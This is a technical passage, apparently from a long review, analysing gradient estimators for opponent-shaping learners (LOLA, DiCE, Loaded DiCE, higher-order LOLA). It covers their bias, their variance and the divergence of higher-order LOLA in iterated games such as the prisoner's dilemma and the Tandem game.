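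With K = 2, the first look-ahead step also changes the starting point of the second. Let M be the matrix that says how player 2's gradient changes with θ₁, and H the matrix that says how it changes with θ₂. The derivative of the final θ₂′ with respect to θ₁ is

(I + αH′)αM + αM′,

where the primes mark values after the first step. A one-step learner needs only M, but a two-step learner also needs H, the opponent's own second derivative. Each further step brings in another factor of the form I + αH, and long products of such factors can make learning unstable.

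Looking ahead also takes more games. A learner with K look-ahead steps plays K + 1 batches for each update. In every batch after the first, it plays against a policy that the real opponent has not adopted, so it needs a simulator and a copy or model of the opponent's policy.

### What the 2018 experiments measured

Foerster and colleagues first checked their estimates in the IPD, where exact derivatives are available. With 100,000 sampled games and fixed policies, the correlation between the estimated and exact entries was 0.999 for gradients and 0.97 for Hessians, the matrices of second derivatives.

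Both correlations are high, but they imply quite different amounts of noise. If the mismatch comes only from sampling noise unrelated to the true values, the ratio of noise variance to signal variance is 1/ρ² − 1, where ρ is the correlation. This ratio is about 0.002 for the gradients and 0.063 for the Hessians. Estimating the Hessians as accurately as the gradients would take about 30 times as many games, although because the published correlations are rounded, the factor could be anywhere from about 17 to 74.

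The learning experiment used games of 150 rounds, a look-ahead rate of 1, a learning rate of 0.3 and batches of 64 games. Over five runs, pairs of LOLA-DiCE agents learned to cooperate, while pairs using the original LOLA update did not learn stably at the same batch size. Foerster and colleagues note that the original method had needed batches of about 4,000.

This shows that LOLA-DiCE as a whole can learn from far fewer games than the 2017 experiments used, but not that DiCE gives a less noisy mixed derivative, since the two estimators are identical on the same games. Unlike the 2017 method, LOLA-DiCE evaluates player 1's return after the opponent's predicted step, keeps the response to that step, and plays fresh games for the final gradient. The experiment did not vary these features one at a time.

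The batch sizes are not directly comparable either. With one look-ahead step, a LOLA-DiCE learner plays two batches per update, or 128 games, which is still about 31 times fewer than 4,000. But Foerster and colleagues, who chose 4,000 in 2017, did not report it as the smallest batch size that works. They also used a learning rate of 0.005 for the policy, a sixtieth of the rate in the 2018 experiments. If the original update ran at the higher rate in 2018, it may have failed partly because its steps were too large.

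Liu and colleagues later got less favourable results when they reran LOLA-DiCE in the IPD. They used ten random seeds because the public code they adapted used only one fixed seed, and its performance depended heavily on which one. Their failure with 128 games, described earlier, makes five runs look like weak evidence that 64 games are reliably enough. It does not directly contradict the success with 64, because their look-ahead rate was 0.3 rather than 1, which weakens the shaping signal.

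### Correct on average, but still noisy

In the example with the two costs, DiCE's estimates correctly average −4, but a single estimate can be far from that. The estimate from one sample is −2/θ if x = 1 and −2/(1 − θ) if x = 0. At θ = ½ both equal −4, so there is no noise. At θ = 0.1 the estimate is −20 a tenth of the time and about −2.2 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 5.3. At θ = 0.01 the standard deviation is nearly 20.

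In a long game, the variance also grows with each differentiation, as the previous section showed, and the proof that the estimator is unbiased does not bound this growth.

We can roughly estimate the accuracy for a batch of 64 by scaling up the noise implied by the 2018 correlations, which used 100,000 games. Under the same assumptions as before, the expected correlation with the exact values is about 0.5 for the gradient and only 0.1 for the Hessian. A better baseline would raise both, and Foerster and colleagues found that a baseline was essential for accurate estimates. If LOLA-DiCE learned from Hessian estimates this poor, it must have relied on errors cancelling over many updates.

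Liu and colleagues compared DiCE with three other estimators on randomly generated decision problems with 20 states and 5 actions. DiCE had high variance in both first and second derivatives and was the least accurate in every comparison. The other estimators used a learned estimate of future return to reduce variance, so the experiment partly tested the effect of variance reduction.

### Bias from a sampled look-ahead step

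LOLA-DiCE can be biased even though every DiCE derivative in it is unbiased, because it evaluates player 1's return after a noisy estimate of the opponent's step. If the return is nonlinear in θ₂, the effects of errors in that step do not cancel on average.

The one-round prisoner's dilemma from earlier shows the effect. Both players cooperate with probability ½, α is 1, and the true shaping term is zero.

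Now suppose player 1 estimates the opponent's step from one round, without a baseline. The estimated step is r₂s₂, and its derivative with respect to θ₁ is r₂s₁s₂. Player 1 gains 2 whenever player 2 cooperates, so the shaping contribution is 2w·r₂s₁s₂, where w is the slope of player 2's cooperation probability at its predicted parameters.

| Player 1, player 2 | Opponent's step | Derivative of the step | Slope w | Contribution |
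|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.235 | −0.118 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | −1.5 | +0.75 | 0.149 | +0.224 |
| Defect, defect | +1 | −0.5 | 0.197 | −0.197 |

All four outcomes are equally likely. The derivative of the step averages zero, as it should, but the contribution averages −0.023. The same round determines both the step and its derivative, so the positive derivative always comes with the smallest slope among the outcomes that contribute. Playing fresh games in step 5 of the algorithm does not remove this bias, because the step and its derivative still come from the earlier batch.

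With N games in the look-ahead batch, the bias is about −0.023/N. At N = 64 it is −0.0004, while the noise from that batch alone has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Using separate games for the step and for its derivative would remove the bias in this example. In general, some bias would remain, because the average slope over noisy points can differ from the slope at the expected point.

The bias in this example falls faster than the 1/√N bound that Liu and colleagues prove, because the return is a smooth function of the opponent's parameters. Their bound also grows exponentially with the number of look-ahead steps, since each step starts from parameters that already contain the errors from earlier steps.

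Playing more games after the look-ahead does not remove the error caused by noise in the look-ahead. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) analyses the general case of placing a sampled average inside a nonlinear function and then averaging the results. With a fixed number of inner samples, the error bounds stay above zero however many outer samples there are. For a smooth function and a fixed total number of samples, the best balance has the number of outer samples grow as the square of the number of inner ones. That analysis gives every outer sample its own inner samples, whereas all the games in LOLA-DiCE's final batch share one predicted opponent, so a larger final batch does not even average out the noise in that prediction.

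In the IPD, noise seems to matter more than this bias. Liu and colleagues separated the two effects by using one estimate for the value of the opponent's step and another for its derivative. Reducing the variance of the derivative estimate improved returns more than correcting the value estimate did.

### What LOLA-DiCE leaves out

Player 1's policy helps generate the games from which player 2 learns, so changing θ₁ makes some batches more likely and others less likely. Because player 2's DiCE objective includes player 1's actions, LOLA-DiCE captures the effect of this change on player 2's *average* step and so obtains the mixed derivative.

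A real opponent, however, takes a step based on a particular batch. Let D be that batch and θ₂′(D) the parameters it leads to. The derivative of player 1's expected return then contains the term

V₁(θ₁, θ₂′(D)) ∇₁log p(D),

where p(D) is the probability of drawing the batch. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, call a term of this kind the sampling correction. It credits player 1's actions with the return that follows from the opponent's actual update. LOLA-DiCE omits it, because the objective in step 6 includes only actions from the final batch. The condition of the DiCE proof therefore fails for the procedure as a whole, since the look-ahead games also affect the final return.

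If player 1's return were linear in θ₂, the average of the sampling correction would equal the shaping term that LOLA-DiCE estimates. The two differ when the return is nonlinear, because θ₁ can change the spread of the opponent's possible steps as well as their average. In the one-round example with N = 1, the correct shaping contribution against an opponent that learns from one sampled round is −0.009. LOLA-DiCE averages −0.023, which matches neither this value nor the 0 that exact LOLA gives.

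Vuorio and colleagues study a single learner that differentiates through its own update. They show that using an estimate of the expected Hessian adds bias if the learner's real update uses sampled data, and they recommend differentiating the sampled update instead. For an opponent-shaping learner, this works only with the sampling correction. Once the batch is fixed, the opponent's sampled step does not depend on θ₁, so its derivative with respect to θ₁ is zero and the shaping signal disappears without the correction. Adding the correction while keeping the DiCE derivative would count most of the signal twice.

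The sampling correction is also noisy. It contains player 1's scores from every game in the look-ahead batch, so its variance grows with the batch size. In the one-round example with 64 look-ahead games, its standard deviation is about 6.5. Subtracting the average return reduces this to about 0.22, compared with about 0.03 for the LOLA-DiCE estimate.

Liu and colleagues accept that the sampling correction gives an unbiased gradient when the inner update is sampled, but defend the expected-step version because it has lower variance. They consider it an open question what LOLA optimises when both players learn online and cannot restart the game. Meulemans and colleagues target the sampled step and treat the opponent's batch updates as part of the environment, which gives an unbiased gradient without higher derivatives.

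## Reducing the variance, and what it costs in bias

DiCE gives an unbiased estimate of the mixed derivative, but its estimates have high variance. A baseline removes the predictable part of the return without adding bias. A critic, which replaces sampled returns with learned predictions, removes more noise, but its errors bias the derivative. A learner can also drop the noisiest terms from the estimator. This works well for single learners, but in a two-player game those terms can contain the shaping signal.

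### Why DiCE's own baseline misses the shaping term

The 2018 DiCE objective of Foerster and colleagues already has an optional baseline. For each sampled action w, the programmer adds the term

(1 − □({w})) b_w,

where □({w}) is the DiCE operator applied to that action alone and b_w is a prediction of the return that w cannot influence. The operator always equals 1, so the term adds nothing to the value of the objective. Its first derivative is −b_w times the score of w, which is what an ordinary baseline subtracts.

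If w is one player's action, its probability depends only on that player's parameters, so the mixed derivative of the baseline term is zero. The baseline therefore doesn't change the variance of the mixed-derivative estimate.

The programmer could instead treat the two simultaneous moves of a round as one joint action. Then □({w}) contains both players' log-probabilities, and the mixed derivative of the baseline term in round t is −b_t s₁,ₜ s₂,ₜ. This corrects only products of scores from the same round.

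In the game with a constant reward of 1, a baseline that predicts the remaining return exactly makes every estimate of the first derivative zero, which removes a variance of about 280,000 at T = 150. It helps the mixed derivative much less, because it corrects only the 150 of 22,500 score products that combine scores from the same round. This lowers the variance from 5.34 million to 5.27 million, or 1.3%. With a discount factor of 0.96, the reduction is about 4%.

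Foerster and colleagues found a baseline essential, but they compared results with and without one only for gradients. *A Baseline for Any Order Gradient Estimation in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Mao, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), which shares five authors with DiCE, states that the original baseline reduces variance only for first derivatives.

### A baseline for pairs of actions

Mao and colleagues add a second term that reuses the same predictions b_w. It changes neither the value of the objective nor the estimate of the first derivative. *Storchastic* (2021), a paper on automatic differentiation with sampled variables, gives a slightly different version of the full baseline. For a repeated game, it amounts to adding

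Σₜ γᵗ □₍<ₜ₎ (1 − □₍ₜ₎) b_t

to the DiCE objective. Here □₍<ₜ₎ covers all actions before round t and □₍ₜ₎ covers both players' actions in round t. The new factor □₍<ₜ₎ links the baseline to earlier actions, which the original term left out.

To see what this removes, suppose each player has one parameter, and let Aₜ and Bₜ be the sums of player 1's and player 2's scores up to round t. The mixed derivative of DiCE plus this baseline is

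Σₜ γᵗ (AₜBₜ − Aₜ₋₁Bₜ₋₁)(Rₜ − b_t),

where Rₜ is player 2's discounted return from round t onwards. The first bracket expands to

s₁,ₜ s₂,ₜ + Aₜ₋₁ s₂,ₜ + s₁,ₜ Bₜ₋₁.

It contains every product whose later score comes from round t, and the baseline now corrects all of them. In the constant-reward game, Rₜ equals bₜ, so the noise disappears.

The correction adds no bias, even if b_t depends on what the players did before round t. Every product in the bracket contains at least one score from round t, so it averages to zero given the history. The shaping signal comes from how Rₜ varies with the actions in round t, and b_t cannot depend on those actions.

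The version by Mao and colleagues links each action only to earlier actions that influence it, a difference that matters for simultaneous games. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) gives an example with two sampled variables that do not influence each other, where this baseline leaves the product of their scores uncorrected. Two players' simultaneous moves are such a pair if the programmer treats them as separate actions.

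In the constant-reward game, if the players can observe earlier moves, this baseline would correct all products except the 150 same-round products. The variance would fall from 5.34 million to about 71,000, a factor of 75. Most of the benefit therefore remains in a long game, but a one-round game would get none, because all its products are same-round products.

Mao and colleagues report that their baseline can "dramatically reduce" the variance of second derivatives, and they also applied it to LOLA-DiCE. In their experiments it reduced the variance of third and fourth derivatives too, but their theory covers only second derivatives. *Storchastic* proves that its version of the baseline is unbiased at every order, which matters for learners that model an opponent as another LOLA learner.

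### Replacing returns with advantages

A baseline removes only what a learner can predict before the round. Much of the remaining noise comes from luck in later rounds, and a critic can remove that noise too.

*Loaded DiCE* makes critics usable at every derivative order. The original DiCE objective pairs each reward with all the actions before it, whereas a critic predicts the sum of rewards after an action. Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster, who wrote the paper, therefore rearrange the sum. Each reward is the difference between two successive returns, rₜ = Rₜ − γRₜ₊₁. Substituting this into the DiCE objective and collecting the terms that contain Rₜ gives

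Σₜ γᵗ (□₍≤ₜ₎ − □₍<ₜ₎) Rₜ,

plus a constant with no derivatives. The bracket is always zero in value, but its derivatives give the correct products of scores.

The learner can now replace Rₜ with an advantage, the expected return after the actions in round t minus the expected return before them. Derivatives of every order remain unbiased if the advantage is exact and the Markov property holds, meaning that the earlier history does not affect future rewards given the current state and actions. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) with one-round memory, the state is the previous pair of moves.

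In the undiscounted 150-round matching game from earlier, the expected return is always zero, so a baseline does not help. Exact advantages lower the standard deviation of the mixed-derivative estimate from about 266 to about 37, because later matches and mismatches no longer affect it. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value then takes about 100 games rather than 5,000.

In practice, the learner has to estimate the advantage. *Loaded DiCE* uses generalised advantage estimation, a standard method that mixes sampled rewards with a learned value function V̂:

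Σₖ (γκ)ᵏ (rₜ₊ₖ + γV̂(sₜ₊ₖ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ₊ₖ)).

Here sₜ is the state in round t, and κ is a mixing parameter between 0 and 1. At κ = 1 the learner uses all the sampled rewards, and V̂ serves only as a baseline. At κ = 0 it uses one sampled reward and estimates all later rewards with V̂, which gives less noise but more bias.

In the matching game, suppose the critic wrongly values the position after a match 1 point higher than the position after a mismatch. At κ = 0, this error adds ⅛ to each round's average estimate of the mixed derivative, whose true value is ¼. The estimate is therefore about 50% too high, and averaging over more games doesn't reduce this bias unless the learner also uses them to improve the critic.

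### What the Loaded DiCE experiments measured

Farquhar and colleagues first tested their estimators on small random decision problems, in which exact derivatives are available. Each problem had five states and four actions, with a reward that depended only on the state and a discount factor of 0.95. They used batches of 512 sequences of 50 steps, except when varying the batch size. They measured the correlation between estimated and true derivatives up to third order.

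With the exact value function as critic and κ = 0, Loaded DiCE needed much smaller batches to converge on the true derivatives than DiCE did, with or without the baseline of Mao and colleagues. To imitate an imperfect critic, Farquhar and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the value of each state. Over 200 batches per setting, lower κ then gave less variance and more bias at every derivative order.

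They also tried the method in meta-reinforcement learning, where a single learner differentiates through its own update. They used Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which looks for initial parameters that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task. A simulated animal had to run in a given direction (CheetahDir) or at a given speed (CheetahVel). Each update used 20 sequences from each of 40 tasks.

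In CheetahDir, performance was poor when κ was too high because the estimates were too noisy, but κ mattered less in CheetahVel. Farquhar and colleagues note that the tasks were short and the critics were simple linear functions, both of which should favour a high κ. A better critic might therefore make a low κ more useful than it was in these experiments.

### Discounting products of distant actions

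Even with a good critic, many score products remain, and most of them contribute only noise. *Loaded DiCE* therefore has a second parameter, λ, that reduces the weight of products whose two actions are far apart in time. For the mixed derivative, a product of scores from rounds i and j gets the weight λ^|i − j|. All products count fully at λ = 1, where the estimator adds no bias of its own, and only same-round products remain at λ = 0.

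The setting λ = 0 closely resembles an earlier estimator, the low-variance curvature estimator, which Rothfuss and colleagues proposed in 2018 as part of a meta-learning method called ProMP. As *Loaded DiCE* presents it, its objective is

Σₜ □₍ₜ₎ Rₜ,

so each return is linked only to the current action. First derivatives are still correct, but higher ones are biased.

Expanding the DiCE operator shows which terms are missing. The operator for rounds 0 to t is the product of the operators for the individual rounds. Writing each of these as 1 + (□₍ᵢ₎ − 1) and multiplying out gives

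□₍≤ₜ₎ = 1 + Σᵢ (□₍ᵢ₎ − 1) + Σᵢ<ⱼ (□₍ᵢ₎ − 1)(□₍ⱼ₎ − 1) + …

Each bracket is zero until the software differentiates it, so a term with two brackets affects only second and higher derivatives, and a term with three affects only third and higher. The low-variance curvature estimator keeps only the terms with one bracket. Adding the terms with two brackets would make second derivatives exact, but a learner of reasoning order 2 would also need the terms with three.

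The same expansion arises in off-policy evaluation, which estimates the return of a new policy from games played under an old one. Each □₍ᵢ₎ then corresponds to the ratio of an action's probability under the new and old policies. Keeping only single brackets adds up the effects of changing the policy in one round at a time and ignores how changes in different rounds interact.

In the random decision problems of Farquhar and colleagues, λ strongly affected the bias and variance of estimates of second and third derivatives. Lower values generally reduced variance and increased bias, although third derivatives had an outlier at λ = 0.75. As expected, the low-variance curvature estimator was biased at second and third order.

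In both cheetah tasks, λ = 1 was too noisy. In CheetahVel, a low but nonzero λ made learning noticeably faster, though performance levelled off at about the same point. Discounting distant products therefore helped these single learners, and the bias did little harm.

### What the dropped products do in a two-player game

A simplified IPD shows what λ does to the shaping signal. Player 1 has one parameter, the log-odds of copying player 2's previous move. Player 2 has one parameter, the log-odds of cooperating. Both probabilities start at ½, and player 1 cooperates on the opening move with a fixed probability of ½. The game uses the IPD payoffs and a discount factor of 0.96.

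As in the full game, player 2 has more reason to cooperate if player 1 copies more often. The mixed derivative of player 2's return measures this effect and is about 6 in a game of 150 rounds.

All of this signal comes from products of scores in consecutive rounds. Player 2 cooperates or defects in one round, and player 1 either copies that move or doesn't in the next. The product of the score of player 2's move, the score of player 1's response and the reward that follows averages ¼ before discounting. Every other product averages zero, including those from the same round.

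The table gives the average and standard deviation of the estimate from one game, using exact advantages.

| λ | Average estimate (true value 6) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 11.7 |

The estimate is most precise at λ = 0, but it contains no shaping signal, so it would not push a LOLA learner toward reciprocity. The low-variance curvature estimator has the same problem if the programmer treats each player's action separately, because the estimator's value for the mixed derivative is then exactly zero in every game.

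A moderate λ is much less harmful. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 removes 5% of the signal and reduces the variance by a factor of four. Lowering it to 0.5 halves the signal but reduces the noise by a factor of eight. In this game, the learner could then make up for the lost signal by doubling the look-ahead rate α, which multiplies the shaping term, and would still have much less noise relative to the signal than at λ = 1.

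This works only because player 1 always responds after exactly one round. If some responses come later, λ weakens them more, which changes the direction of the shaping term as well as its size. A response after ten rounds keeps 60% of its signal at λ = 0.95 but 0.1% at λ = 0.5. A larger look-ahead rate cannot restore the balance between earlier and later responses.

These estimates also depend on a good critic. With plain DiCE and no baseline, the standard deviation would be above 160, mostly because the average payoff is far from zero. The learner should therefore start with a baseline and advantages, which need not add bias, and lower λ only if the estimates are still too noisy.

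### Why dropping them is safer for a single learner

Meta-reinforcement learning needs the second derivative of one learner's return with respect to its own parameters. This derivative includes a term for how the learner's scores change with those parameters, which remains even at λ = 0, whereas the mixed derivative contains only products of scores.

Farquhar and colleagues give another reason why dropping distant products may be harmless. They cite a 2016 analysis by Furmston and colleagues, which found that these terms often become small as a policy approaches a local optimum. Once a learner has nearly the best action probabilities in every state, small changes to those probabilities barely affect its return, so a product that ends with one of the learner's own later actions averages close to zero.

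In a two-player game, this argument covers only half of the products. The products in which player 2 acts after player 1 shrink as player 2 approaches its best response. The signal for reciprocity is in the products in which player 1 acts after player 2. These need not shrink, because they depend on how player 1's response affects *player 2's* return, which neither player's own learning pushes towards an optimum.

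A learner could therefore discount the two halves differently. In the simplified IPD, dropping only the products in which player 1 acts first leaves the average at 6 and lowers the standard deviation from 11.7 to 3.6. This adds no bias because player 2's incentives are the same in every state. If player 2 also responds to player 1's moves, the dropped products can carry some signal, and the bias would depend on how far player 2 is from a best response.

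### Biases that these methods leave in place

Better baselines and advantages do not restore the sampling correction that LOLA-DiCE omits. Vuorio and colleagues tested the single-learner version of this problem in a bandit, a task with one decision and no later states. They compared four estimators of the gradient for a set of learning rates, from nine starting points.

An unbiased finite-difference estimator and the estimator with the sampling correction both converged to a local optimum. A naive estimator without the correction moved away from the optimum, and DiCE also failed to stay there. A bandit has only one step, so there are no products across time to discount, and the estimators from ProMP and *Loaded DiCE* reduce to DiCE. The bias in this experiment is therefore unrelated to λ.

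Shortening the look-ahead also reduces variance but increases bias. *One Step at a Time* (2021) measured this tradeoff for a single learner that differentiates through several of its own updates. The study used 2,048 gradient estimates at a time and measured bias against a 40-update calculation. As the number of updates increased, the bias fell and the variance rose. An opponent-shaping learner faces a similar choice when it decides how many of its opponent's updates to predict. Unlike a low λ, a one-step look-ahead still includes the opponent's immediate response to reciprocity.

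### Loaded DiCE in opponent-shaping experiments

Later opponent-shaping work has adopted the advantage-based estimator. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) uses Loaded DiCE with generalised advantage estimation in all its experiments with sampled games. Its version of the operator covers the actions of all agents, so it also corrects products of simultaneous moves.

*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah et al., 2025) uses opponent shaping to train agents that cope with unfamiliar partners. Training an agent to expose its partner's weaknesses can fail in a cooperative game, because the agent can sabotage the task. Rational Policy Gradient avoids this by giving each such agent a separate training partner, called a manipulator. The agent learns only to do well with its manipulator, while the manipulator differentiates through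 the agent's updates and steers it towards policies that expose weaknesses in others.

Lauffer and colleagues set λ to 0.95 in small matrix games and 0.99 in three larger environments. A product of scores keeps about half its weight when the scores are 13 or 14 steps apart at 0.95, or about 69 steps apart at 0.99. These settings kept most of the short-range products that a λ near zero would remove. They set κ to the same values, so their advantages relied heavily on sampled rewards.

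One test of Rational Policy Gradient used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The aim was to train two policies that use different strategies but each work well with a copy of themselves. In one kitchen layout, an existing method without shaping scored 240 when each policy played with its own copy, but 1.25 when the two policies played together, because the agents blocked each other's access to the plates. Rational Policy Gradient scored 240 in both cases. Its shaping gradients were evidently good enough to prevent sabotage here, but the result does not show how much λ, the critic or other features of the method contributed.

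To deal with unreliable gradients, Lauffer and colleagues limited the size of the manipulators' gradients and found it important to normalise each agent's advantages across its training partners. They avoided PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy, because its clipping might interfere with higher-order gradients. In their diversity experiments, adding manipulators made training about three times slower.

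They used batch sizes of 128 to 512 and report that they needed large batches to stabilise learning. They still list the high variance of sampled higher-order gradients as a limitation.

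## Why deeper reasoning orders can diverge with exact gradients

Even with exact derivatives, the update can fail to settle as the reasoning order rises. Depending on the game and the look-ahead rate, it can alternate between two values or grow without limit. Baselines, critics and larger batches make a sampled derivative more accurate, but they cannot prevent either outcome.

### The HOLA recursion

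Let h₁ⁿ be the change that an order-n learner makes to player 1's parameters, and h₂ⁿ the same for player 2. (The superscript is an order, not a power.) Willi and colleagues define higher-order LOLA (HOLA) by

h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)]

h₂ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₂[L₂(θ₁ + h₁ⁿ, θ₂)].

The recursion starts from an opponent that does not update, so order 0 gives the naive update and order 1 gives exact LOLA. The learner uses the same rate α for its own step and for the step it assumes its opponent takes.

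The learners compute this whole chain at their current parameters, before either updates. They play no games and draw no samples, so n counts rounds of calculation. Training can also diverge over time at a fixed order, but that is a separate problem.

The formula also shows where the extra derivative at each order comes from. By the chain rule, the gradient in the first line is

∇₁L₁ + (∇₁h₂ⁿ)ᵀ∇₂L₁,

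with both derivatives of L₁ taken at the opponent's expected new parameters. The second term differentiates the opponent's entire order-n update once more.

Letcher (2018), in *Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games*, a master's thesis, writes out the order-2 update after a Taylor expansion at each level:

−α∇₁L₁ + α²∇₁(∇₂L₁ · ∇₂L₂) − α³∇₁(∇₂L₁ · ∇₂(∇₁L₂ · ∇₁L₁)).

The first two terms are the LOLA update. Order 2 adds the third term, which contains third derivatives. Each correction also has one more factor of α than the one before, so Letcher expects it to be smaller. This holds when α is small relative to the derivatives it multiplies.

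### The Tandem game at a look-ahead rate of 1

The Tandem game, which Letcher and colleagues introduced in their 2018 paper on stable opponent shaping, is simple enough to follow by hand. Player 1 controls x, player 2 controls y, and their losses are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y.

Both players want the sum x + y to be close to zero, but each also wants its own number to be large. Both naive gradients are zero whenever x + y = 1, so every point on that line is an equilibrium. At the symmetric equilibrium, x = y = ½, each player's loss is 0.

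With s = x + y and α = 1, the naive update is 2 − 2s for each player. An order-1 learner playing as player 1 therefore predicts that the sum will be s + (2 − 2s) = 2 − s after its opponent's step. In this prediction, raising x by 1 makes the opponent lower y by 2, so the sum falls by 1. When the predicted sum is positive, raising x seems to help player 1 in two ways, because it increases player 1's own number and brings the sum closer to zero. The resulting update is 6 − 2s.

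An order-2 learner expects that update from its opponent. It predicts a sum of 6 − s and computes an update of 14 − 2s. Willi and colleagues prove by induction that the order-n update is

2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y).

The part of the update that depends on the current parameters is the same at every order, but the constant grows from 2 at order 0 to 6, 14, 30 and so on, roughly doubling each time. On the equilibrium line, a naive (order-0) learner leaves its parameter unchanged, a LOLA (order-1) learner adds 4 to it, and an order-5 learner adds 124.

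Each learner in this chain correctly computes its response to the opponent it assumes. The divergence comes from repeatedly substituting one update into the next. Estimation error and the growing derivative order cannot be the cause, because the losses are quadratic.

### What happens at other look-ahead rates

The proof by Willi and colleagues covers only α = 1, but the same calculation works at any rate. Write the order-n update as

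c − (1 − u)(x + y).

If player 2 makes this update, the sum becomes us + c, so u measures how much of an increase in x remains in the sum after player 2's expected response. At u = 1 player 2 doesn't respond, at u = 0 it cancels the increase exactly, and at u = −1 it takes away twice as much as player 1 added.

Substituting this into player 1's loss gives (us + c)² − 2x. Differentiating with respect to x and multiplying by −α gives an update of the same form, with new values

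u → 1 − 2αu² and c → 2α(1 − uc).

The recursion starts from u = 1 and c = 0, which corresponds to an opponent that stays fixed. The rule for u is the quadratic map, a standard example in chaos theory.

The table shows the update from order 0 to order 4 at a point where x + y = 0, so that it equals c.

| α | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.168 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
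| 0.3 | 0.600 | 0.456 | 0.353 | 0.492 | 0.351 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 30 | 62 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 95.4 | 7,314 | 43 million |

At α = 0.1 the update has almost settled by order 2. At α = 0.3 it also converges, but slowly, alternating above and below its limit because each order reacts to the one below. If player 1 assumes its opponent is unresponsive, it makes a large correction to the sum. A learner one order higher assumes its opponent will make this large correction, so it makes a small one. The next order up assumes a small correction from its opponent, so it makes a large one again.

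Whether the swings die out depends on α. The rule for u has a balance point where u = 1 − 2αu², and near it each further order multiplies the remaining error by 1 − √(1 + 8α). This factor is −0.34 at α = 0.1 and −0.84 at α = 0.3. It reaches −1 at α = 3/8. Above that rate each correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects, so the recursion moves away from the balance point. (At a few isolated higher rates, such as about 0.772, the sequence happens to land exactly on the balance point and stays there.)

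Just above α = 3/8, the update ends up alternating between two values as the order increases. At α = 0.5, the alternation is exact from order 1 on: learners of odd order add 1 to their parameter regardless of the current parameters, while learners of even order subtract x + y. Each added level of reasoning therefore changes the whole update, and no order is a sensible place to stop. Above α = 5/8, the cycle has four values, then eight, and beyond about 0.70 the sequence often never repeats.

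In this middle range, u stays between −1 and 1. At α = 1, u reaches −1 and stays there, while c grows exponentially. When α is above 1, u diverges too. Each order then roughly squares u, so the update grows doubly exponentially and its number of digits roughly doubles with each order.

### Comparing the calculation with published losses

Willi and colleagues measured how far HOLA updates are from consistency in the Tandem game. Two update rules are consistent if each is the correct shaping response to the other, so the HOLA recursion maps the pair to itself. The consistency loss is the squared difference between a pair and the recursion's output for that pair. For order-n HOLA, this is the squared difference between the order-n and order-(n + 1) updates, summed over both players.

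At α = 1 the difference is 2ⁿ⁺² at every point, so the loss should be 2²ⁿ⁺⁵. The published values are 128 for LOLA, 512 for HOLA3 and 131,072 for HOLA6, which exactly match the formula for orders 1, 2 and 6. For order 3 the formula gives 2,048, so the HOLA3 column appears to contain order-2 results.

The other rates require two assumptions. The first is that x and y are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the region that Willi and colleagues give for this game. The second is that they divided the loss by α², which amounts to comparing gradients rather than steps. The second is a guess, but the numbers then fit reasonably well.

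| α | Order 1: calculated | Published | Order 2: calculated | Published | Order 6: calculated | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 128 | 128 | 512 | 512 | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| 0.5 | 13.3 | 12.81 | 13.3 | 14.05 | 13.3 | 12.35 |
| 0.3 | 2.54 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 2.05 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.08 | 0.0092 | 0.009 | 0.0000018 | 0.000002 |

The published values are averages over 1,000 random points, which explains some of the mismatch. At α = 0.3 and 0.1, the middle column again fits order 2 better than order 3, for which the calculation gives 1.54 and 0.0011, respectively. As predicted, the loss falls as the order increases at α = 0.1 and 0.3, stays about the same at 0.5, where the update alternates, and grows rapidly at 1.

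A value of α that allows convergence in one game can be far too high in another. Willi and colleagues also tested the Balduzzi game, with losses ½x² + 10xy and ½y² − 10xy, in which the players affect each other much more strongly. The recursion is linear in this game, and every two orders multiply the remaining error by −200α², so it should converge only for α below about 0.071. The published losses are consistent with this threshold. At α = 0.05 they fall from about 20 at order 1 to 4 at order 3 and 1 at order 6, while at α = 0.1 they rise from about 300 to 1,000 and then 20,000. In this game, the published values match their labelled orders.

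### Deeper reasoning without the shaping term

One might suspect the shaping term, since it is what makes each learner differentiate through the one below. Removing it helps only partly. Suppose each learner predicts its opponent's order-n step but treats that step as a fixed number, as LookAhead does. In the Tandem game the recursion becomes

hⁿ⁺¹ = 2α(1 − s − hⁿ).

Each order now multiplies the remaining error by −2α, so the recursion converges for α below ½ instead of 3/8. Above ½ it still diverges, but only exponentially. The version of HOLA that takes a Taylor expansion at each level, as in Letcher's formula, converges only for α below ¼.

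*K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of recursion without shaping. At each level, every agent takes a gradient step from its current parameters against the parameters the others reached at the previous level. The method needs only first derivatives at any depth. The paper bounds the difference between consecutive levels under a Lipschitz assumption, which limits how fast one agent's gradient can change as the others' parameters change. For two players, if L is that limit and η is the learning rate, each level changes the update by at most ηL times the change at the previous level, so the recursion converges whenever ηL is below 1. In the Tandem game L is 2, which gives the same learning-rate threshold of ½.

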